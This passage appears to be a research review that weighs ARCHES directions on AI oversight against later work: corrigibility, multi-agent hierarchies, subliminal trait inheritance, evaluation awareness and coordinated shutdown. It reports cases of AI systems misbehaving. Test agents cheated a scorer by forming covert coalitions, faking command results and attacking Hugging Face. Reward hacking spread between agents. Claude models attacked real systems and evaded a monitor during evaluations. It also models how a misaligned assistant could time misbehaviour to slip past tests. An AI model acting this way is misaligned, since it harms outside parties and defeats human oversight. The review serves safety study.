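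Companies now address shutdown in their published rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows a model to object to an instruction or decline to take part, but asks it not to resist correction or shutdown through deception or sabotage. In the terms of ARCHES, this is corrigibility without complete deference. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec is based on faithfulness to human intent, within limits set by the company and subject to human oversight. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats the human's decision as evidence. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is stricter. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than get around the rules, and it ranks human control above finishing the work, as Nayebi's scheme does. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Testing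 is needed to show whether training makes models follow such rules.

Direction 10 is *absorbed*, with good fit. Researchers are working on the problem ARCHES described, including alternatives to uncertainty about the goal, but they mostly start from work that predates ARCHES, either a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues or the off-switch game. None of the proposed designs has yet been shown to work in a powerful system.

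### Direction 11: deference to humans

In the off-switch game, Rob asks Alice because she probably knows better than Rob whether she would like the hotel. Dr Betty expects Allan to give the wrong answer, so by Rob's reasoning she should give him the drug without asking. The game therefore does not explain why she should ask him. Direction 11 is about decisions like hers.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, make it possible to calculate what such deference costs. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the deletion program is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know. Running the program has these values, while not running it is worth 0:

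| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the modern one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, which is 0.75 higher. The best plan for both of them therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what she wants.

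Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less when the person knows more. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also make the assistant defer less. But if it could tell the person everything it knew, she could safely make every decision. Work on transparency is therefore directly useful here, because deferring loses less when the system can explain what it has seen.

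A designer can also accept the loss. In the one-round version of Nayebi's scheme, the agent always waits for approval when it can, so it would average only 1 in the file example. That loss may be reasonable in exchange for protection against a system with the wrong goals, a danger the file example excludes by assuming shared goals. Critch and Krueger wanted experiments on this trade-off, to find the balance of deference and autonomy that best limits rare disasters when designers have specified a system badly.

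Garber and colleagues' paper builds on the off-switch game. They worked at CHAI, as Critch did, but a shared institute doesn't count as acknowledged influence. Direction 11 is *absorbed*, with partial fit. The theory can be used to calculate the value of deference in small games, but not yet to determine which decisions a power grid's AI system should leave to its operators.

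## One human overseeing many AI systems: coordination, reports and hierarchy

Critch and Krueger's examples of one person directing many AI systems included delivery fleets and pairs of programs learning to play Pong. A more familiar case today is a language model that divides a job among copies of itself. Each copy is an *agent*, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser in a loop until it finishes its task.

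Critch and Krueger's test for separate systems depends only on whether the connections between them carry comparatively little information. These copies can therefore count as many systems even though they are the same model and serve the same user.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the arrangement that the company recommends starting with:

1. A user gives a task to a lead agent, which plans how to divide it.
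2. The lead agent does some parts itself and starts subagents for the rest.
3. Each subagent works in its own *context window*, the text a model can take into account at one time.
4. Each subagent returns a condensed result and stops.
5. The lead agent combines the results into an answer.

A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and typically returns 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's engineering posts. If it uses 40,000 and returns 2,000, the lead agent receives a twentieth as much text as the subagent used. Because this connection is so narrow, a lead agent with ten subagents counts as eleven systems. The count is less clear when the agents also share a folder of files, which can carry far more information than a summary.

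The user writes the request and reads a summary of summaries. Anthropic warns that important details often disappear after findings have passed through the lead agent several times. But the system is designed to condense findings. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic describes search as compression, with subagents exploring different aspects of a question and keeping only the most important findings.

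ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* gives figures for Research, a Claude feature that works this way. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from how the agents are organised.

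### Direction 13: rigorous coordination models

Economists have a precise theory of a single rational decision-maker, who acts to maximise the expected value of some score. Critch and Krueger wanted a similar theory for a group that serves one goal. It would have to cover the messages members send each other and the norms that restrain each member for the good of the group, such as a rule against overwriting a colleague's file.

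Critch and Krueger suggested starting from a model called a *Dec-POMDP*. Each of $n$ agents sees only part of the situation $s$ and chooses an action $a_i$ based on what it has seen. All agents then receive the same reward, $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The problem is to find decision rules for the agents that together maximise the average total reward. The model defines success for a team, but it doesn't explain why one way of organising the team should work better than another. Critch and Krueger found no theory explaining this behind any of the training methods they reviewed.

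Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent systems depended on elaborate prompts, and predicted that this would change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported experiments in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given specific roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. All the games were bad, and how the groups were organized made little difference.

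The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 agents running on two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Agents running on two newer models avoided conflicts by each keeping largely to their own files. Only the agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their changes. These measurements are useful, but nobody had predicted the results from a theory.

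Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao (2025) concluded from theory that giving one agent authority over an outcome can prevent *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), but they explain that the theory did not predict their results. The theory concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, whereas the experiments measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when alone fail to do so in a team. Direction 13 is *absorbed*, with poor fit, because researchers can measure teamwork but can't yet prove much about when a team will be safe.

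### Direction 14: interpretable machine language

In 2020 it was reasonable to expect that cooperating AI systems would invent their own codes, because simple programs had already developed rudimentary languages in training. Critch and Krueger suggested penalising machines whenever a person could not follow their messages. Language models made this less urgent because they can write to each other in English.

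People can struggle to follow a conversation between agents even when it is in readable words. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

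The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The delegated analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

Some messages were also hard to understand because they were long strings of capitals, full of abbreviations and terms the agents had coined. METR at first thought one recurring term meant a project phase, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name.

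At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained faked results of commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Critch and Krueger had worried about *steganography*, in which machines hide messages inside innocent-looking text, but these agents were hard to follow even without it.

Direction 14 is *absorbed*, with partial fit. Language models produce readable messages, though nobody pursued that ability for oversight. There is still no dependable way to follow thousands of agents at once.

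### Direction 15: relationship taxonomy and detection

Critch and Krueger wanted a richer vocabulary for relationships between AI systems than "cooperative" and "competitive". In their office story, Alice insists on checking Bob's newsletter before he sends it. The two may want exactly the same thing and still disagree, perhaps because she doubts his judgement or because she wants others to know she approved it.

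Later researchers have mainly classified failures. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise two schemes from 2025. Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion, while Mert Cemri and colleagues sort failures into system design faults, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. These schemes help people describe what went wrong, but Direction 15 also calls for recognising a dangerous relationship in time to intervene.

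Reading the agents' messages will not always be enough to detect coordination. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents competed to sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which anyone reading the channel would have noticed. But when the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

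Agents can also come into conflict without any reason to be enemies. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The copies mistook one another's interference for deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling accounts. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. Critch and Krueger had suggested tools that would alert developers to such conflicts. In Anthropic's test, the agents themselves often asked for a human to intervene after making peace.

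On the OpenAI message board, agents that should have had no relationship formed a coalition. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others passed on its assignments or recruited agents that were willing to risk failing their own tasks for the group. ARCHES warns that unexpectedly good coordination could make a group of AI systems far more powerful than its developers realise.

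OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, a claim outside the scope of METR's investigation. If this is true, a tool that detected messages between supposedly isolated agents might have given a warning two months before the attack. The tool would have to monitor more than the planned connections, because agents may open others. Direction 15 is *absorbed*, with partial fit, and detection is the weaker half.

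### How cheating spreads

Agents can also influence each other just by leaving their work where others can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer.

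Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After that, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and what they found there had a large effect:

| Comparison | Cheated in the first case | Cheated in the second case |
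|---|---|---|
| The record held only honest work, or an accepted cheat | 4% | 94% |
| An audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, or the acceptance stood | 68% | 96% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an empty record or an accepted cheat | 32% | 70% |
| In networks of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour or at least one | 2% | 44% |
| After a teammate's warning, with the cheat unlabelled or accepted | 20% | 82% |

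In one experiment, cheating spread between AI agents even when a reviewer caught it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed work also cheated. A manager who rejects bad work but leaves it in the shared folder may therefore still be spreading it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would help, and labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

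It is less clear why agents copy cheats. They may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. But seeing a cheat also gives them code that passes when every correct solution fails, which could explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

The results may not carry over to ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had the same kind of flaw, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating also stopped on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

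### Direction 16: interpretable hierarchical reporting

A hierarchy lets one person supervise a lot of work. If she oversees eight AI managers, each manager oversees eight others, and each of those oversees eight workers, she is responsible for 512 workers but reads only eight reports. Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems in middle management to write reports that people could understand and keep records that they could inspect. Such reports raise the same faithfulness problem as the explanations in Direction 1.

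Srinivasan and colleagues tested a small hierarchy in which one AI project manager divided a job among eight AI programmers, who could not message each other. In the main task, the team had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

The team could not meet both of its goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them and treating nobody else would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see whether a team would balance the goals the same way as a single agent running on the same model.

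The teams gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability or from a good result on a different task.

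Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain much of the sepsis result. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and notice that it would miss patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is a correlation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

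Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did a group chat or telling every programmer that safety was its personal responsibility. Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager was no better, probably because agents that never test the whole program have little to report. The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. With these changes, Opus 4.6 was still about 8 points behind in the news task.

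In a third set of tests, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams scored worse on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent, and adding an independent ethics lead closed the gap. Most of the other models had smaller gaps. All the agents were Claude models, so an ethics lead may not work for models from other developers.

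A report can also omit decisive evidence. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The information all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was scattered among them. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

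In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind borrow the term *zone of indifference* from management theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass down a slightly mistaken instruction because no single step looks forbidden. The researchers want agents to question such instructions or ask a person to check them.

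ARCHES probably had little influence on this work. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Vaid cites it. Srinivasan and colleagues do cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and a 2024 survey that Krueger co-wrote, so ARCHES may have influenced them indirectly. Tomašev and colleagues use the word "delegation", but they credit the concept to a 1998 paper and take many of their ideas from the study of human organisations. Direction 16 is therefore *absorbed*, with partial fit. Developers have built hierarchies that produce readable reports, but a person at the top cannot assume the reports are complete.

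### Direction 17: hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning

Critch and Krueger thought it would be better to have people at most levels of such a hierarchy than only at the top. More people would keep their jobs and skills, and each could be held legally responsible for the systems below them. The AI systems would refer uncertain decisions to these people and learn from the answers. ARCHES warns that institutions might build the hierarchy without most of these people, to save time or avoid accountability.

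The first half of that warning describes current practice well. Anthropic's guide to coordination covers five arrangements and mentions a human overseer only once, as someone to call when one agent keeps rejecting another's work. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, AI agents filled every position, including safety lead. The OpenAI agents on the message board had middle managers that no person had appointed.

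Speed and cost are enough to explain this. A person at each level would slow down a system whose main attraction is that many agents work at once. There is no evidence here that companies left people out to escape blame. ARCHES warned that advances in hierarchical reporting might mostly make AI systems more capable if institutions did not involve enough people. Anthropic's Research feature fits that description, since the advantage Anthropic reports for it is better research.

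The person at the top of the hierarchy is not well placed to notice when agents fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected. They sorted these failures into 23 types, including exceeding the agent's authority and misreporting what it had done, and asked 73 experienced users about examples of each type. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had already experienced a failure thought it easier to notice, so practice may help.

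Nobody yet knows how many agents one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues call this number the human's *span of control*. They expect it to depend on the task, with closer and more expensive supervision for critical work.

Adding people at every level might not be enough either. If each person watched only one part of the job, they could repeat the mistake of the AI programmers, who stayed within their own assignments. Human organisations have the same weakness, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster as an example. Their results suggest giving at least one person a view of the whole system and the authority to change any part of it, but the researchers did not test a human in that role.

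Direction 17 is *dormant*. RLHF trains models on a limited amount of human judgement, which Critch and Krueger considered part of the solution, but the raters do their work before release and do not supervise the agents afterwards.

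## Descendants, copies and the shutdown of a group of AI systems

An agent that starts subagents creates new AI systems, and the person in charge may not know how many there are. ARCHES has two directions on systems that multiply. Direction 18 (purpose inheritance) is about whether the systems an AI system creates keep to its purpose. Direction 20 (self-indication uncertainty) is about how a system should act when copies of it may be running elsewhere. A group of systems is also harder to shut down when its members multiply, a problem Critch and Krueger left to future researchers.

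### Direction 18: purpose inheritance

Critch and Krueger call system B a *descendant* of system A if A's actions created B, and they count B's descendants as A's too. A has a *heritable purpose* if its actions and the collective actions of its descendants all benefit some objective. Human survival was the objective that mattered most to them. They compare A to a company whose subsidiaries might abandon its mission or found further subsidiaries that do.

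An AI system can create a descendant intentionally, on a person's orders or by accident. A lead agent creates a subagent intentionally if its plan requires one. A coding model that writes the training program for next year's model acts on a person's orders. A program that searches through millions of possible algorithms could create a descendant by accident if the best algorithm it finds is itself an AI system.

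Critch and Krueger wrote that researchers could either design systems that never create descendants or find out whether a purpose can be made heritable. The first option now looks unrealistic because AI companies use existing models to help build new ones. At Anthropic, an AI auditor constructs simulated environments for testing new models, and other models grade the results. When the company searched its records for security incidents in 2026, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. Staff could not check all the graders' verdicts by hand.

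A new model therefore has many contributors, some human and some artificial. ARCHES does not specify how large a contribution must be to count as creation, and Critch and Krueger said that a rigorous definition was still missing.

The best evidence on inheritance comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on those numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

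*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased texts faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. A developer would find no sign of an unwanted trait by reading the training data.

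Researchers dispute how widely this applies. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, developers who retrain the whole model may face less risk. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models that showed the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

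The trait passed on in the experiments, a fondness for cats, is also very different from a purpose. The experiments show that a student can pick up something its developers did not intend. Direction 18 also needs a way to make sure that each generation passes on an intended purpose. In the theory Critch and Krueger cited for this, systems use logic to reason about their successors, which creates a problem of self-reference. A consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In the simplest designs, a parent can therefore verify only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own.

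The verdict for Direction 18 is *dormant* for the definitions and proofs and *revived* for the concern that motivated them, because these experiments on inherited traits date from 2025 onwards.

### Direction 20: self-indication uncertainty

An AI system may be running in a test, in real use, or on a hacker's computer. Critch and Krueger suggested that developers should perhaps build powerful systems to take these possibilities into account, which they hoped would make the systems easier to correct. A system with a goal it can pursue only in the real world would have a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order might be part of a test and disobeying could prevent its release. The danger was that a system able to reason about tests might learn to recognise them.

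Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, calculate how much this incentive could achieve. In their example, a company puts a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if it never writes insecure code in a test. The assistant is misaligned, and after release it gains 1 point each time it writes insecure code and 0 otherwise. It can't tell tests from real tasks or remember earlier ones, so it has to choose one probability $p$ of misbehaving for all of them. Its expected score is

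$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

where the first factor is its chance of passing every test. The score is highest when $p$ is 1/1001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of release, and if the company does release it, it writes insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 tasks. An assistant that recognised every test would be sure of release and could write insecure code all 10,000 times.

The result is better still if the assistant gains from behaving well after release, as the system in ARCHES does. By Kovařík and colleagues' general formula, even 0.001 points for each secure answer would make it best for the assistant never to misbehave. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper, summarises an earlier result of the same kind, that misaligned AI systems with imperfect recall either slip up or behave well to avoid detection if there are enough hidden tests.

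These results depend heavily on the system being unable to tell real use from testing. If the assistant will probably see something after release that could only occur in real use, it can behave perfectly until then. The company would then learn nothing from its tests, however many it ran.

Current models can partly tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts can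 also be distinguished from real ones using models' internal activity, with a score above 0.7 in all six models it covers.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Writing style also affected the answers, since the judges generally rated conversations involving Claude models as more like real use. But Li and colleagues also review evidence beyond ability. In earlier studies, when researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the models' safety-related behaviour also changed.

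### Models that took the real world for a test

ARCHES warned about systems that recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had instead mistaken real systems for part of a test. The models were taking hacking tests that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

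Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. The company thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too generous. Two of the models had called the internet a simulation, but most of the evidence was against this. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a second configuration error prevented it from doing so, and it attacked machines it took to be part of the exercise.

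Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. Anthropic later showed the results of these actions, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified results this way in about 1% of cases.

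This seems to count against Critch and Krueger's hope in 2020 that doubt about being in a test might make a system more careful. Mythos 5 used the possibility of a test as an excuse. Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

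Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. All three did so only after describing the setting as fake in some way. The setting was in fact fake, so it is hard to tell what they would have done in a real one.

One defence of the hope is that Critch and Krueger had in mind a system that aims to be released and would lose something by failing a test. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise. A model whose only goal is to finish the exercise has no reason to consider what happens afterwards.

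No one told the models to stop during the incidents either. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Another model, an unreleased research one, had searched for new targets after its assigned one shut down. When its instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing that target.

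Mythos 5 also expressed very little doubt. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then cut this to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead. Even a 5% chance should have stopped it. If attacking a real company does more than 19 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good, a 5% chance of the harm outweighs a 95% chance of the benefit.

The replays are strong evidence against the idea that uncertainty alone makes a system humble, because more doubt did not make Mythos 5 more careful. They are little evidence against the narrower argument that a system which wants to be released will behave well while it can't identify tests. Developers may not know which kind of system they have. Uncertainty could restrain a model that is scheming to be released, but a model that just wants to finish its task could use it as an excuse.

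Training may be part of the cause. Much of it takes place in simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume a situation is simulated when they are unsure. Anthropic also left out some early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure when it trained Mythos 5, and now considers this a mistake. The model's reasoning also misled an AI monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the written reasoning from the record.

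Direction 20 is *absorbed*, with partial fit. Researchers now study it as evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues, who do not cite ARCHES, and others have measured how well models recognise tests, but much less work has been done on building in the kind of uncertainty Critch and Krueger wanted.

### Shutting down a group

Critch and Krueger described two ways that shutting down a group of AI systems can go wrong even if each system has a good shutdown procedure.

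A shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be unsafe when several systems use it at once. Suppose ten AI systems answer emergency calls. Each takes 100 calls an hour and could take 120, and its shutdown procedure is to pass its calls to the others. If one system stops, the other nine can take 1,080 calls an hour, which is more than the 1,000 coming in, so testing the shutdown of any single system would reveal no problem. If two stop, the remaining eight can take only 960, and 40 callers an hour get no answer. If the owner stops all ten, each passes its calls to systems that are also stopping, and nobody gets an answer.

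A shutdown may also miss some of the group, and the systems left running may be dangerous without the rest. Critch and Krueger's example is a pilot who takes off while the air traffic controllers are on strike. In a pharmacy, one agent might place 40 orders for medicines a day while a second cancels the 36 that are unnecessary. If a shutdown command reaches only the second agent, the first keeps ordering as before, and 80 orders go out over a weekend instead of 8.

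Descendants make it easier to miss something when shutting down a group of AI systems. Critch and Krueger asked what it means to shut down a system that has already sent a copy of its source code to another system.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which predates ARCHES, considers self-driving cars that each use a method meant to keep interruptions from affecting what the car learns. The method fails in a group because the cars also learn from one another's behaviour. More recently, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended the off-switch game to two AI systems that can each act or ask for human supervision. When the systems are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them may become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, which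 is hard to foresee from the game with one system. Both papers are about how systems respond to human intervention, and neither covers what happens to the emergency calls.

The law offers little guidance on stopping AI systems. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

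Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a design that addresses both failures, for use when developers test AI agents. The test environment keeps a record of all the work each agent starts or hands to others, and the agents cannot alter it. A *coordinated shutdown* then goes as follows:

1. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over.
2. The shutdown controller disables anything set to start when an agent goes silent.
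3. It uses the record to stop the agents, cancel their running and scheduled tasks, and revoke their access.
4. An independent verifier looks for anything still running or able to restart.

With this design, the owner of the emergency line would need to have a replacement in place before stopping the ten systems, and the verifier should find that the pharmacy's ordering agent is still running. The record is also a rough list of each agent's descendants, which the theory behind Direction 18 has not yet provided.

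Lu does not cite ARCHES and reports no tests of the design. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well to be safe. The controller also can't stop anything outside the evaluator's control, such as a copy an agent has sent to someone else's computer.

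## Many humans directing one AI system: deliberation, disagreement and shared control

The shutdown procedures described so far depend on somebody being entitled to give the order. When several people share one AI system, they may disagree about whether to stop it, what it should do, or how dangerous it is. In ARCHES, these people are usually a committee of representatives from states, companies or other groups, overseeing a powerful system such as one that distributes electricity. Later researchers have mostly studied members of the public discussing the retirement age or dividing money among charities. How well this research fits ARCHES depends partly on whether methods that help the public would also help overseers.

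### Direction 4: AI-assisted deliberation

Transparency tools present information about a system in a form people can understand. Direction 4 aims to help people think well about that information, so that they reach decisions they would endorse on reflection. Critch and Krueger classed it under single/single delegation because a lone overseer also needs such help, but they expected it to be useful for settling disagreements between people.

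The later work that fits best is about a single human overseer. It addresses *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can judge AI work that is too complex for them to check unaided. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) review the main methods in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. In critique, an AI model points out possible problems in a piece of work. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that this helped people notice more flaws in summaries. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Some promising evidence suggests that debate works better than a single critique, but the question is still open. A third method breaks a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Researchers tried this in 2021 on summaries of whole books, using a model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

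These methods address the danger Critch and Krueger named, that overseers might overlook a system's misalignment or prepotence. They help a committee less, because two overseers who each consult an assistant may come back with better arguments for the positions they already held. The ideas behind the methods also predate ARCHES, which cites a 2017 proposal by Paul Christiano for breaking hard questions into easier ones. Direction 4 is *absorbed*, with partial fit.

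### Direction 23: moderating human belief disagreements

Critch and Krueger wanted a service that would help overseers settle disputes about facts. They started from a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976 about two people who begin with the same probabilities and revise them perfectly by Bayes' rule as they learn different things. If their current probabilities for a claim are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

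Suppose Ann and Ben both start out 50% sure that an AI system has a dangerous fault. Each runs a separate test, which a faulty system fails 80% of the time and a sound one fails 20% of the time. The system fails both tests, so each of them is now 80% sure. When they exchange figures, each can infer that the system failed the other's test too, and both move to 94%. If the system had passed Ben's test, he would have said 20%, and both would have moved to 50%.

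Real overseers do not meet these conditions. They start with different views about how dangerous AI is, they make reasoning mistakes, and they may suspect each other of bluffing. Critch and Krueger cite two results that relax the theorem a little. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that people who meet the other conditions can come close to agreement by exchanging a limited number of messages. In 2013, Ziv Hellman bounded how far apart people can end up when they start from different probabilities.

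Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement but not truth. Suppose Ann sees one of two tossed coins and Ben sees the other. Asked how likely the coins are to match, each says 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although they could work out the answer by combining what they saw. A moderator has to get them to say what they saw, because their opinions alone show no disagreement to resolve.

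The best evidence that an AI system can change factual beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued against the theory. Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment. In the second, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

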